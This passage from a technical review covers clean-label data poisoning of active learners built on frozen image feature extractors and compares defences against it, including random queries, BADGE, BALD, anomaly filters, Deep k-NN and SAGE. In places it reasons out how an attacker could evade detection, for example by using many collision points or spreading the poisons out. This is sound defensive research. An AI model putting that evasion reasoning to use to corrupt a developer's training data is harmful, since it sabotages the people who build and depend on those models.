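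Lu and colleagues also tested an attack that turns every training image into an "unlearnable example" by adding noise that makes the label easy to predict. A network trained on these images learns the noise rather than the content. The attack cut the accuracy of a network trained from random weights to under 20%. When training began from the pre-trained extractor and updated every layer, accuracy was 68.8% in the same-dataset setting and 66.1% in the transfer setting. With the extractor frozen, it was 82.2% and 85.2%, a loss of less than eight points in each. A frozen extractor cannot learn to respond to new noise, which presumably protects it.

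### Comparing the damage per poison

Active selection seems to make poisons more damaging, but dividing the loss by the number of poisons does not settle how much more.

| Experiment | Clean labels | Labelled poisons | Loss (points) | Loss per 100 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning, STL-10, one-layer head | 20 | 500 | 51.5 | 10.3 |
| Active learning, CIFAR-10, one-layer head | 20 | 500 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
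| No selection, CIFAR-10, transfer setting | 50,000 | 1,319 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| No selection, PatchCamelyon | 5,000 | At most 150 | 15.3 | At least 10.2 |

The last two rows are for feature matching without the abnormal images. On CIFAR-10, a poison did about six times as much harm with active selection as without it, but the two classifiers also had very different accuracies before poisoning, at 43.2% and 93.0%. PatchCamelyon does not fit this pattern, since each of its poisons did as much harm without an acquisition function as a poison did in the STL-10 experiment. The number of clean labels and the fit between extractor and task evidently matter a great deal too.

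A clearer difference is the share of the labelled set that is poisoned. In the CIFAR-10 active learning experiment, poisons were 1.2% of the pool but 96% of the final labelled set. Without active selection, poisons that make up 3% of the data also make up about 3% of the labelled set. To reach 96% in Lu and colleagues' set-up, an attacker would have to add 1.25 million poisons to the 50,000 clean images. Müller and Böttinger's attacker needed far fewer because the acquisition function selected the poisons for labelling, and also needed to know much less about the developer's data and training.

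In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the developer keeps every clean label, so the whole loss comes from damage to the head. The results therefore show that natural-looking poisons can damage the head. They also suggest that the damage is modest when clean labels greatly outnumber the poisons, even when the poisons are optimised to cause it. Only 20 clean labels would do much less to offset the poisons, but no experiment here covers that case.

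### Guessing the wrong extractor

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* directly tests whether targeted feature collisions work when the attacker does not know the developer's extractor. For each of 50 frog pictures, Zhu and colleagues made five poisoned ship pictures, optimising them against 18 substitute networks of six architectures at once. They then trained linear heads on eight other frozen networks. Six shared an architecture with the substitutes but had different random starting weights, and two had architectures the attacker had not used.

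The collisions succeeded at most half the time on each of the eight networks, although all eight had learned from the same images as the substitutes. Optimising against many networks also left visible traces of the target in some poisons, such as the outline of a fish in a picture of a hook.

Zhu and colleagues did better by surrounding the target with poisons rather than moving every poison onto it, so that the target's features were a weighted average of the poisons' features. Any linear head that puts all the poisons in one class must then put the target there as well. Success rates were close to 50% or higher on most of the networks. The method requires all the poisons to have the same label, so it would have to be changed to keep an active learner uncertain.

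More recent studies measure transfer between the large encoders that developers now download, though they use attacks on already trained classifiers rather than poisons. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) altered images to push their features as far as possible from those of the originals, then tried the same images on other encoders, comparing 18 in all. Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. It was more likely between small and large versions of an encoder trained with the same method, but even then it often failed.

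In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images built on the frozen encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin (a transformer network for images). The attack's success rate is the share of previously correct predictions that it turned wrong.

| Attacker's encoder | Detector's encoder | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIP | 100% |
| Swin | Swin | 99% |
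| DINOv2 | DINOv2 | 56% |
| CLIP or Swin | The other of the two | About 56% |
| CLIP or Swin | DINOv2 | 8–10% |
| DINOv2 | CLIP | 31% |
| DINOv2 | Swin | 28% |

A wrong guess about the extractor therefore weakened the attack but did not always defeat it. DINOv2 resisted attacks even when the attacker knew the detector used it, which is some reason to expect that collisions would also be harder to produce on it. Musso and colleagues attribute this resistance to DINOv2's training method but did not test that explanation separately.

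In both studies, the features only had to move somewhere harmful. A collision requires the features of hundreds of different images to move to the same place, so it would probably transfer less often than these figures suggest.

A theoretical argument seems at first to point the other way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a network's input from attacks that alter its internal features directly. It considers two networks that compute the same outputs from differently arranged features, $\tilde f(x)=Q^{-1}f(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. Input attacks transfer perfectly between them. If $Q$ is a random rotation, an attack on the features loses nearly all its effect when transferred. With 2,048 features, its average effect on the second network is about 2% of its effect on the first. In tests on ten ResNet-18 networks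 that differed only in their random seeds, attacks on pixels also transferred, while attacks on internal features mostly did not.

In feature collision, the attacker changes only the image, though the attack can look like the second kind because its goal is a point in feature space. Because the change is to the image, the collision carries over to the second extractor in Gupta and colleagues' example. If $f(x_1)=f(x_2)$, then $\tilde f(x_1)=Q^{-1}f(x_1)=Q^{-1}f(x_2)=\tilde f(x_2)$. All-zero features also stay at zero. For either result to hold, the second extractor must be insensitive to the same differences between images as the first, but it need not arrange its features in the same way. The measurements on real encoders suggest that this condition often fails, particularly for images an attacker has altered.

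Developers who modify a public extractor create a smaller mismatch with the attacker's copy. Pulfer and colleagues made attack images using the public DINOv2 and tested them on modified copies. The images cut accuracy to 0.2% on the original and to 10.4% after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. After full fine-tuning, accuracy was 92.4%. An attacker's copy of a public extractor may therefore still work against a developer who has adapted that extractor with LoRA.

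An attacker who is unsure which extractor the developer uses has two options. One is to optimise each poison against many encoders. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) applies this idea to attacks on CLIP, using encoders with varied architectures and training datasets, and tests the attacks on encoders outside that collection. The encoders it optimises against are all CLIP encoders, so the method is less relevant to an attacker who cannot tell whether the developer uses CLIP or DINOv2.

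The other option is to make a separate set of poisons for each likely extractor. Five sets of 500 would take about two to three days on a laptop at the speeds Müller and Böttinger report, if the other extractors are no slower. Only the set for the right extractor would collide, and the rest would be slightly noisy pictures with correct labels. The attacker would also need to get five times as many images into the pool, which is probably harder than making them.

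### Examples that a learner prefers but cannot learn

Active learners can use their labeling budget badly even when no data is poisoned. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested five models on four datasets for visual question answering, in which a model sees a picture and a question about it and chooses an answer from a fixed list. Two datasets were small, with pools of 4,000 and 5,000 questions about food and sports and 20 possible answers each. The others were VQA-2, with a pool of 400,000 questions, and GQA, with 900,000.

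The experiments compared eight selection strategies: random choice, least confidence, two versions of entropy, BALD (which looks for disagreement between copies of the model with different units randomly switched off) and three versions of Core-Set (which picks examples far from those already labelled). Each round added labels for 10% of the pool, and the starting set ranged from 5% to 50%.

The active learners generally did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse. Least confidence had a slight advantage with one model on the two small datasets. One of the five models was a logistic regression on averaged word vectors and image features from a pre-trained ResNet-101, which is close to a linear head on a frozen extractor. Most strategies matched or did worse than random choice with this model too.

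To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole labelled pool and recorded the probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples in VQA-2, this probability stayed low throughout. The active learners selected a large share of the hardest examples in the early rounds and turned to easier ones only as those ran out. With 400,000 questions in the pool, the hard examples could fill two and a half to three batches.

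Mislabelled data could not account for so many hard examples. Karamcheti and colleagues looked at a random sample of 100 from VQA-2 and GQA and found that every one belonged to a recognisable group, which they call a collective outlier. In VQA-2, the questions required reading text in the picture or knowing something that the picture did not show, such as what a car's emblem stands for. In GQA, some questions needed several steps of reasoning and others had more than one right answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

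They then removed the examples with the lowest product of average confidence and variability during training, and repeated the active learning experiments on the rest. When they removed half the pool, active learning needed only a third to half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25% of the pool, and smaller still at 10%.

This is good evidence that unlearnable examples were holding the learners back, but the largest gain, from removing 50% of the pool, may not come only from removing them. Hard examples made up at most 30% of the pool, so at least two-fifths of the examples removed at that level must have been something else. Some were probably very easy examples, whose confidence hardly varies and whose product can therefore also be low. The smaller removals isolate the hard examples better, and they produced smaller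 gains. The method is also useful only for diagnosis, because it needs a label for every example in the pool before active learning begins.

The original experiments are now five years old, and which examples count as unlearnable depends on the model. Current vision-language models can read text in pictures, so the large group of VQA-2 outliers that require this would be easier for them. Questions with several right answers would still be a problem for any model trained to give only one. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, entropy sampling started slowly on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with a learner that begins with examples too hard for it, though they did not test that explanation.

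Collective outliers resemble colliding poisons because labeling some of them does little to reduce the model's uncertainty about the rest. Text in pictures is hard to learn for a similar reason. A person can read the word on the car, but the model's features do not capture it, just as a frozen extractor discards what distinguishes a poisoned horse from a poisoned ship. Questions with several right answers are different, because even perfect features would not determine the answer.

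The main difference is that natural outliers do not have identical features. A model can memorise the answer to one without contradicting its answer to another, though this will not help it with the next. It cannot do this with poisons whose features collide exactly, because it must give them all the same answer. The damage also differed in scale. Active learning on VQA-2 mostly lost its advantage over random choice, whereas the poisoned learners in the 2021 experiments fell far below their clean counterparts. The labelling budgets may explain this as much as the examples do, since a learner that labels 40,000 questions per round eventually runs out of hard ones, while 500 poisons were enough to use up a budget of 500.

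The two kinds of data would also affect selection rules differently. Core-Set kept choosing the outliers because they differed from the examples already labelled, but colliding poisons have almost the same extracted features as one another. Its failure on visual question answering is therefore not evidence that it would fail against a collision attack. BALD's failure is more worrying because BALD is designed to measure only the uncertainty that labels can reduce, so in principle it should have avoided many of these questions. Karamcheti and colleagues estimated that uncertainty from ten randomly thinned copies of each model, and the copies' predictions continued to differ on questions that none of them could learn to answer.

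## Changing the sampling rule as a defence

Colliding poisons use up the labelling budget because the acquisition function ranks them first, so a developer could change the function. The most direct test of this defence against an attacker dates from 2017 and used small linear classifiers without a feature extractor. Its effect on learners that use frozen features has only been predicted. The most promising changes are choosing a share of the queries at random and using a rule called BADGE, neither of which reduces accuracy much when there is no attack.

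### A mixed strategy under attack

In *Adversarial Learning* (2017), David J. Miller, Hu and colleagues tested a learner that switches between two acquisition functions. They were responding to a 2014 paper by Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (a different Miller), whose attack seemed to rely on annotators mislabelling some of the poisoned samples. In the 2017 experiments, the attack did harm without any mislabelling.

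The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. It started with ten labelled examples and a pool of 190, and requested one label at a time. The attacker knew the labelled data, the pool and the current boundary. In each round, the attacker projected all the examples onto the boundary, where the classifier is least certain, and added the projection it would probably learn least from.

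With probability $p$, the learner chose an example by its expected utility. It calculated this by adding the example to the labelled set with each possible label in turn, retraining, and estimating how well the new classifier would do on all the data. Otherwise, it chose the example nearest the decision boundary, which is ordinary uncertainty sampling.

On artificial two-dimensional data, the attack on pure uncertainty sampling raised the error for about 15 queries, after which the learner recovered. The harm lasted much longer when the learner had to tell handwritten fives from sixes using 784 pixels. In that task, uncertainty sampling chose the attacker's example every time, and it went from the best strategy without an attack to the worst under attack. The mixed strategies all performed about equally without an attack, but under attack they improved steadily as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75.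 Expected utility on its own chose too many examples from one class, which led to a poorer boundary.

David Miller and colleagues report error curves averaged over ten trials, so the size of the benefit is hard to state exactly. They also describe mixing uncertainty sampling with random selection, but the results they discuss for mixed strategies use expected utility instead of uncertainty sampling. Purely random selection did well under attack and poorly without one. These results indirectly support adding random queries to an uncertainty-based learner.

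Their attacker added one poison per round, whereas a collision attacker puts hundreds in the pool at the start. Expected utility should still help, because a new label scores higher if it makes the classifier more confident in its existing predictions for the rest of the pool. Each unlabelled poison contributes $\sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y)\,p_{\text{new}}(y)$ to that part of the score. If the old prediction is uniform over ten classes, this equals 0.1 whatever the new prediction is, so the other 499 poisons don't raise the score for labelling one. But with 4,500 examples and ten classes, each query would require 45,000 retrainings, unless the developer scored only a random subset.

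### What random queries guarantee

Random queries take little computation, and their benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose a learner has 500 queries and a pool of 4,000 clean and 500 poisoned examples, as in the STL-10 experiment. If every entropy query selects a poisoned example, pure entropy sampling yields no clean labels. Making 250 of the queries at random, with the pool at its starting proportions, would yield about 222.

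| Share of random queries | Expected clean labels | Expected poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
| 10% | 44 | 456 |
| 25% | 111 | 389 |
| 50% | 222 | 278 |
| 100% | 444 | 56 |

If the learner alternates between entropy and random sampling, the random queries yield about 229 clean labels. The true number would be slightly higher because the entropy queries remove poisons from the pool.

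An attacker can reduce this number only by adding more poisons. Learning more about the extractor, the head or the acquisition function does not help. With 4,000 poisons in the pool, about half of a random draw would still be clean, and the attacker would have had to supply as many images as the developer.

Random queries do not fully solve the problem. In this example, more than half the labelling budget still goes to poisons, and the head still trains on their contradictory labels. The 222 clean labels should restore most of the accuracy if the shortage of clean labels causes most of the harm, but Müller and Böttinger's experiment did not establish that it does.

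The effect of random queries on accuracy depends on the rule they replace. In the 2026 experiments on frozen DINOv2 features by Nguyen and colleagues, a fully random learner finished 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points behind margin sampling on three datasets, but 0.4 to 3.7 points ahead of entropy sampling. A developer using entropy sampling on such features might therefore gain accuracy by adding random queries. Random selection also needed more labels than margin sampling on CIFAR-100, where it reached 89.8% accuracy with 2,000 labels, while margin sampling reached 90.7% with 1,600. A half-random learner would presumably fall less far behind margin sampling than a fully random one.

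### Core-set, BADGE and BALD

Other acquisition functions might avoid the poisons without relying on chance. Three common ones work as follows:

- **Core-set** selection, in its usual version, repeatedly picks the pool example farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour.
- **BADGE**, the method of Ash and colleagues, represents each example by the gradient that it would produce in the head's last layer if the predicted class were correct. It then picks a batch whose gradients tend to be both large and different from one another.
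- **BALD** picks examples with the most reducible uncertainty (the mutual information between the label and the model's weights), often estimated by comparing copies of the model under dropout.

The predictions below about their behaviour on exact collisions follow from these definitions. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of these predictions on colliding poisons.

Core-set should select only one poison. The poisons' all-zero feature vector is unusual, so the learner may well pick one early. Once that poison is labelled, all the others are at distance zero from a labelled example and rank below any clean example with different features. The contradictory labels don't affect selection because core-set ignores labels and predictions.

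**BADGE should select at most one poison per batch.** It chooses examples with k-means++, which picks the first at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest gradient already in the batch. With a linear head and $\mu=0$, the poisons' weight gradients are all zero. A zero gradient can be far from the long ones chosen so far, so a poison can still be selected, although ranking by gradient length would put it last. Once one poison is in the batch, the others are at distance zero from it and cannot be added.

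A learner with a budget of 500 labels would therefore lose at most 50 if it requested them in batches of ten, or five if it used batches of 100. A learner that requests one label at a time would use only the first step of k-means++, which is random selection. BADGE needs reasonably large batches for this protection.

**BALD with dropout should select no poisons at $\mu=0$.** If all the copies predict 10% for each of ten classes, each prediction and their average have an entropy of $\ln 10$, so the mutual information is $\ln 10-\ln 10=0$. For a linear head with dropout on its input features, switching off features that are already zero changes nothing, so every copy gives the same prediction, whether or not it is uniform. The mutual information is therefore zero both before and after the first poison gets a label.

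### Tests with duplicated data

The nearest experimental evidence comes from pools containing copies of the same example. *BatchBALD* (2019) selected ten examples at a time from Repeated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates. Plain BALD did worse than random selection because it scores each example separately, so copies of a high-scoring digit fill the batch. The paper's new method, also called BatchBALD, scores the batch as a whole and performed well despite the copies. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) repeated the comparison and again found that BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD recovered after some rounds.

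Scoring a whole batch together does not always prevent repetition. In a small example with batches of two, *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) found that BatchBALD chose the same location twice because its score hardly penalised repeats.

*A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning* (2022) reports a similar test on STL-10, one of the datasets in the collision experiment. Entropy sampling was very sensitive to copies. A method that clustered the pool was more robust when it took one example from each cluster, but it behaved much like entropy sampling when it took several. The protection seems to come from how a rule spreads its choices rather than how it measures uncertainty.

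These experiments support the predictions only within a single batch, before the model is trained on the new labels. Labelling one copy of a digit should make the model confident about the other copies by the next round, but it can stay uncertain about colliding poisons. Core-set should still avoid them because it also compares candidates with examples labelled in earlier rounds. BADGE compares candidates only with the current batch, so it could pick another poison every round.

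Ash and colleagues argue that the randomness in k-means++ makes BADGE converge to a good solution eventually, "even for adversarially constructed datasets". They give this as a reason for its robustness but do not report testing it against an attack. Eventual convergence is also of little use to a developer who can label only 500 examples, since the labels may run out first.

### How an attacker could respond

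The original attacker does not know the acquisition function, but could guess that a developer uses a diversity-based or hybrid rule. Zhi and colleagues expect that attacks on these rules would need to use distances or clusters in feature space. A collision attacker already controls the features, so this would be a fairly natural extension.

An attacker could use several collision vectors. With 50 distant points and ten poisons at each, one from every class, core-set would waste about 50 labels instead of one. BADGE could waste 50 in every batch, which over five batches of 100 would be 250 labels, or half the budget. However, only one of the points can be the zero vector, and Müller and Böttinger found that other collision vectors worked less well against their entropy-based learner.

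Core-set has a more basic weakness, because an attacker doesn't need collisions to exploit it. If each poison's features are far from those of every other example, core-set will select the poisons individually. Five hundred such outliers could use up 500 queries, if the attacker can create them without making the images look strange. The harm would come mainly from lost labels, since the labels would no longer contradict each other at one point in feature space. *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning* (2023) warns that core-set and rules combining diversity with uncertainty tend to fail when the pool contains outliers, even without an attacker.

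If the poisons share a single non-zero $\mu$, BADGE and BALD lose the protection that $\mu=0$ gives them. If $\mu$ is as long as a typical clean feature vector, a poison with a uniform prediction over ten classes has a BADGE gradient nine times as long as that of a clean example on which the head is 90% certain. BADGE would then be very likely to choose a poison in each batch, but only one if the collision is exact. BALD is more vulnerable. Dropout now removes different parts of $\mu$ in each copy of the model, so the copies can give different predictions, and since standard BALD has no rule against repetition, the poisons could fill whole batches. A two-layer head can have this problem even when $\mu=0$, because its hidden values are generally not zero.

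On DINOv2 and DINOv3, where an all-zero vector is practically impossible, neither the zero-gradient argument for BADGE nor the dropout argument for BALD applies.

Inexact collisions matter less for core-set. The losses in the original experiment may imply that the poisons end up at 4% to 14% of their original distance from zero. If so, two poisons whose remaining features point in unrelated directions would be about 6% to 20% of that original distance apart. With only a few hundred labels, clean examples are probably farther than this from their nearest labelled neighbour, so core-set should still select them over the poisons.

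For BADGE, small leftover feature differences at $\mu=0$ give gradients roughly as long as those of clean examples that the head classifies with 90% confidence, so the poisons should not stand out. These differences can do more damage when $\mu$ is non-zero, because a tiny difference can change the predicted class when ten classes are nearly tied. BADGE uses the predicted class to calculate its gradient, so poisons with different predicted classes get very different gradients. The limit then rises from one poison per batch to about ten for each collision vector.

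### Accuracy on frozen features

A safer rule is of little use if it makes the ordinary classifier much less accurate. Gupte and colleagues compared acquisition functions on frozen DINOv2 features with a linear head, requesting an average of one label per class per round. Nguyen and colleagues followed the same training protocol in 2026. The table gives the accuracy they reported after 20 rounds from a random start, averaged over five runs. Food101 contains photographs of dishes, and DomainNet-Real photographs of everyday objects.

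| Acquisition function | CIFAR-100 | Food101 | DomainNet-Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.8% | 88.2% | 82.8% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| Margin | 91.2% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| Core-set | 88.9% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| BALD | 89.6% | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| PowerBALD | 91.2% | 90.1% | 84.7% |
| BADGE | 91.3% | 90.2% | 85.0% |

BADGE was slightly more accurate than margin on all three datasets, so a developer would lose no accuracy by choosing it. Core-set was less accurate than random selection on all three, and was 14 points behind it on Food101 in the fourth round (62.8% against 77.0%). A developer would do better to use random selection than core-set, also because an attacker cannot steer random selection with outliers.

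Gupte and colleagues also improved uncertainty sampling with a method that takes little compute. To choose $B$ examples to label, they shortlisted the $50B$ most uncertain examples, grouped them into $B$ clusters and took the example nearest each centre. Clustering raised the accuracy of entropy sampling on CIFAR-100 by 15.9 points in round four and 3.5 points in round 16.

Clustering should also group colliding poisons together, but this helps only if the shortlist contains other examples. With ten classes and batches of ten, the shortlist has 500 places. Müller and Böttinger's 500 poisons could fill them all, and the whole first batch would then be poisons. In the second round, ten clean examples would enter the shortlist, and clustering could begin to favour them. An attacker with 1,000 poisons could keep the shortlist full for 50 rounds, enough to use up 500 queries. This defence may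 therefore only double the number of poisons the attacker needs, unless the developer makes the shortlist much longer.

DropQuery, Gupte and colleagues' own method, uses the same idea but without a shortlist of fixed size. It makes three copies of each feature vector, drops 75% of the features at random from each, and shortlists the example if most of the copies get a different predicted class from the original. Poisoned examples whose features are all zero would never be shortlisted, because dropout does not change them. Near-ties at other points would be shortlisted easily, but they could not displace clean candidates, and the clustering step should then group them. DropQuery is worth testing against the collision attack because it also performed well on CIFAR-100, reaching 91.4% in round 16 compared with 89.2% for random selection.

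Nguyen and colleagues' method, the most accurate in the 2026 comparison, might be more exposed than BADGE. It favours images on which the head and CLIP disagree. CLIP may still classify a horse poisoned against DINOv2 as a horse, with high confidence, while the head's confidence is low. The method also spreads its choices using CLIP's features, in which the poisons would probably be as varied as ordinary images, so neither step would detect that the head treats them as the same example. The calibration of the two predictions could weaken this effect, but only an experiment would show by how much.

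### Randomised and combined rules

Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising the acquisition function or combining several, so that an attacker cannot optimise against a fixed rule. They did not test either defence, although purely random selection in their experiments picked poisoned samples at about the rate expected by chance.

PowerBALD, from *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021), is a randomised rule that performs well without an attacker. It draws examples at random, with higher BALD scores making selection more likely, whereas plain BALD takes the highest-scoring examples. On Repeated MNIST, the paper's randomised rules beat both BALD and BADGE. On frozen features, PowerBALD finished 1.6 to 5.8 points ahead of plain BALD, which also suggests that the randomness improves accuracy.

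Random sampling gives less protection against poisons the more strongly it favours high-scoring examples. Suppose a learner draws examples with probability proportional to their entropy, and each of 500 poisons scores 2.30 nats while each of 4,000 clean examples scores 0.54. Poisons would make up about 35% of the first draws, compared with 11% under uniform random selection. If the learner squared the scores before drawing, the share would rise to about 69%. A developer who tunes the exponent for accuracy alone could remove much of the protection without noticing.

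How much combining rules helps depends on which ones the developer picks. Alternating between entropy, margin and least confidence would achieve little, since all three favour inputs with uniform predictions. If the learner chose at random between BADGE, random selection and entropy for each batch, the attack would fully control only about a third of the labelling budget.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, lists four kinds of examples that may be useful to select in practice: high-entropy examples, outliers, random examples, and examples likely to belong to a category of interest. Selecting outliers is risky if collisions are a concern, because an all-zero feature vector is an outlier.

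*Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) describes a hybrid sampling rule that safeguards against some poisoning, although the paper does not present it as a defence. The rule fills half of each batch with varied examples on which the model has low confidence, and half with varied examples on which it has high confidence. Poisons with near-uniform predictions could not be selected for the high-confidence half, so at least 250 of 500 queries should go to clean examples. Those examples may improve the head less than random ones would, since it already classifies them confidently. An attacker who knew the rule could also add ordinary-looking images that the model classifies confidently, but these would have correct labels and would waste queries without contradicting anything the head had learned.

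## Anomaly checks, human inspection and retraining as defences

A developer can also keep the sampling rule and either try to remove the poisons or change the extractor so that the poisons no longer collide. A filter's timing matters as much as its accuracy, because a filter that runs before labelling can save the labelling budget. One that needs labels protects only the head, unless the developer uses its results to clean the rest of the pool.

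### Checks on unlabelled features

Before labelling, a developer can look for feature vectors of unusual length, or for examples that look different but have nearly equal features. Apparently no one has published a test of either check on colliding poisons, so what follows is inferred from the original experiment's figures.

An exact collision at zero should be easy to flag. The developer already has the features, so computing their lengths takes almost no time, and Müller and Böttinger call an all-zero vector "highly uncommon" in clean data. Their poisons' feature vectors only came close to zero, but they were still much shorter than those of the unmodified images and recordings. They were about 4% to 14% as long if the reported losses are squared distances, and 2% or less if they are plain distances. Setting aside every example whose feature vector is shorter than a quarter of the pool's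 median length would probably catch most of the poisons on all three datasets. It would also remove some clean examples, such as blank frames or silent recordings, but few of those would be worth labelling.

Checking feature lengths is useful mainly against collisions at zero. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found substantial overlap between the feature lengths of clean and backdoored images.

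An attacker could evade the length check by making the poisons' features collide at those of a real photograph, which have an ordinary length. On extractors that rescale their features, such as DINOv2, the attacker has to choose a non-zero vector anyway. Avoiding the zero vector would probably weaken the attack, since other collision vectors worked less well for Müller and Böttinger.

The other check can still detect a collision that the attacker has moved. The developer finds each example's nearest neighbours in feature space and tests whether they also look alike. This test needs a separate measure of similarity, such as features from a different public extractor, because harmless reposts of one photograph also have nearly equal features. A horse and a ship whose ResNet-50 features coincide would probably have very different DINOv2 features. The CIFAR-10 pool of about 40,500 examples contains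 820 million pairs, which a graphics card can compare within minutes. Much larger pools would need an approximate search.

An attacker could evade this check too by spreading the poisons out a little. Suppose the developer flags pairs less than a distance $r$ apart. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, 500 points can all be $r$ apart from one another while each is only $0.71r$ from their common centre. The attacker can therefore avoid creating any flagged pairs without moving the poisons far from $\mu$.

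However, spreading the poisons out gives the head differences to learn from, and steering 500 images to separate points is harder than steering them all to one. The developer can also raise $r$ until the check starts to flag ordinary neighbours. Only an experiment could show whether the attack still works once the poisons are as far apart as clean images.

### Contradictory labels

The developer gets a much clearer warning from the first few labels. If the pool contains 50 colliding poisons from each of ten classes, the first two the learner selects have different labels 90% of the time, and the first three include at least two different labels 99% of the time. A developer who compared each new label with those of its nearest labelled neighbours would almost always see the contradiction within three queries. Removing every unlabelled example very close to those examples in feature space would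 save nearly all the remaining budget.

The attacker cannot easily avoid this alarm, because the conflicting labels are what keep the learner uncertain. Poisons that all belonged to one class would raise no alarm, but the head would soon become confident about them. The attacker would do better to use many collision points. If each point uses up three of the developer's labels, the attacker needs about 167 points to exhaust 500 queries, and only one of them can be the zero vector.

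Annotators' mistakes and ambiguous pictures would cause some false alarms. Requiring three different labels at nearly the same point before raising an alarm would prevent many of these and take only a few more queries.

### Deep k-NN and spectral signatures

Established filters also use labels, but their designers built them to catch a different kind of poison. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, find the $k$ nearest labelled neighbours of each training example in feature space. They remove the example unless its label is the most common, or tied for most common, among those neighbours. In a targeted feature collision, a poison labelled "frog" lies among examples labelled "airplane", so the filter removes it.

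Peri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons for CIFAR-10. With $k=5000$, it removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. A simpler filter, which removes the examples farthest from the average features of their class, caught only 395 poisons. The right $k$ depends on the number of poisons, which the developer doesn't know, but Peri and colleagues found that setting $k$ to one to two times the size of the largest class worked well.

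These results depend on clean examples outnumbering the poisons around them, but active selection can make poisons the majority. If Müller and Böttinger's 20 starting labels included two from each class, then after 500 queries spent on poisons, each class would have 52 labelled examples, 50 of them poisons, and the guideline would give a $k$ between 52 and 104. A poison's nearest neighbours would then be a nearly random draw from the other poisons. Its own label would be the most common among them only about 10–15% of the time, so Deep k-NN would remove most of the poisons.

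It would probably remove most of the clean examples too. Each has only 19 clean neighbours, so at least 33 of its 52 nearest neighbours are poisons with various labels. The developer would be left with a few dozen poisons and perhaps two or three clean images.

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, would do worse. It handles one class at a time, so the mixture of labels at $\mu$ makes no difference to it. For each class, the developer subtracts the average feature vector $\bar\zeta$ from every example's features $\zeta_i$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. The outlier score is

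$$\tau_i=\big((\zeta_i-\bar\zeta)^{\top}v\big)^2$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poisoned examples from clean ones if the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ is below one half and the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds each group's variance in any direction.

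With 500 clean images and 50 poisons in a class, the averages would have to be about 8.1 standard deviations apart. A tight cluster at zero might well meet that condition, so the method could work on a large, mostly clean dataset. In the active learning experiment, however, 96% of the examples are poisoned. The class average lies almost exactly at $\mu$, so the clean examples become the outliers, and the method would remove them and keep the poisons. In the simplest case, where the two clean examples in a class have identical features, their outlier scores are 625 times those of the poisons.

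Spectral signatures can also fail when poisons are a small minority. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, a 2019 paper on a clean-label backdoor, tested the defence against 100 poisons and assumed the defender knew which class was poisoned. The defence still found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes, and almost half for only one pair, because the poisons' features were not well separated from those of clean examples.

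### SAGE and the need for verified poisons

SAGE, the data-cleaning method of Han and colleagues, relies on a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned or clean. The default for CIFAR-10 is two poisons and two clean images from each of the ten classes. An extractor that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 computes features for every image, and SAGE estimates the probability that image $i$ is a poison as

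$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The sums run over the verified examples, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ is a constant learned in advance. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. With two verified poisons and 20 clean examples, SAGE removes the image only if the average weight of the poisons is at least ten times that of the clean examples.

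Han and colleagues tested three targeted attacks that use no trigger, including feature collision. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every CIFAR-10 setting and removed 1.5–2.0% of the training data. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. The results for feature collision were:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Attack success, no defence | Poisons found by SAGE | Images removed by SAGE | Poisons found by Deep k-NN | Images removed by Deep k-NN |
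|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 490 | 995 | 34 | 221 |
| 16 | 25% | 497 | 769 | 85 | 273 |
| 22 | 35% | 496 | 831 | 115 | 303 |

Deep k-NN did far worse here than in Peri and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that they counted only sets of poisons that had fooled an undefended model, so the poisons must have come close to their target. Most of the feature-collision attacks in the newer test failed even without a defence, and many of those poisons probably stayed among images of their own class, where their labels looked normal. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Deep k-NN also found fewer than half the poisons from a stronger attack that nearly always succeeded without a defence.

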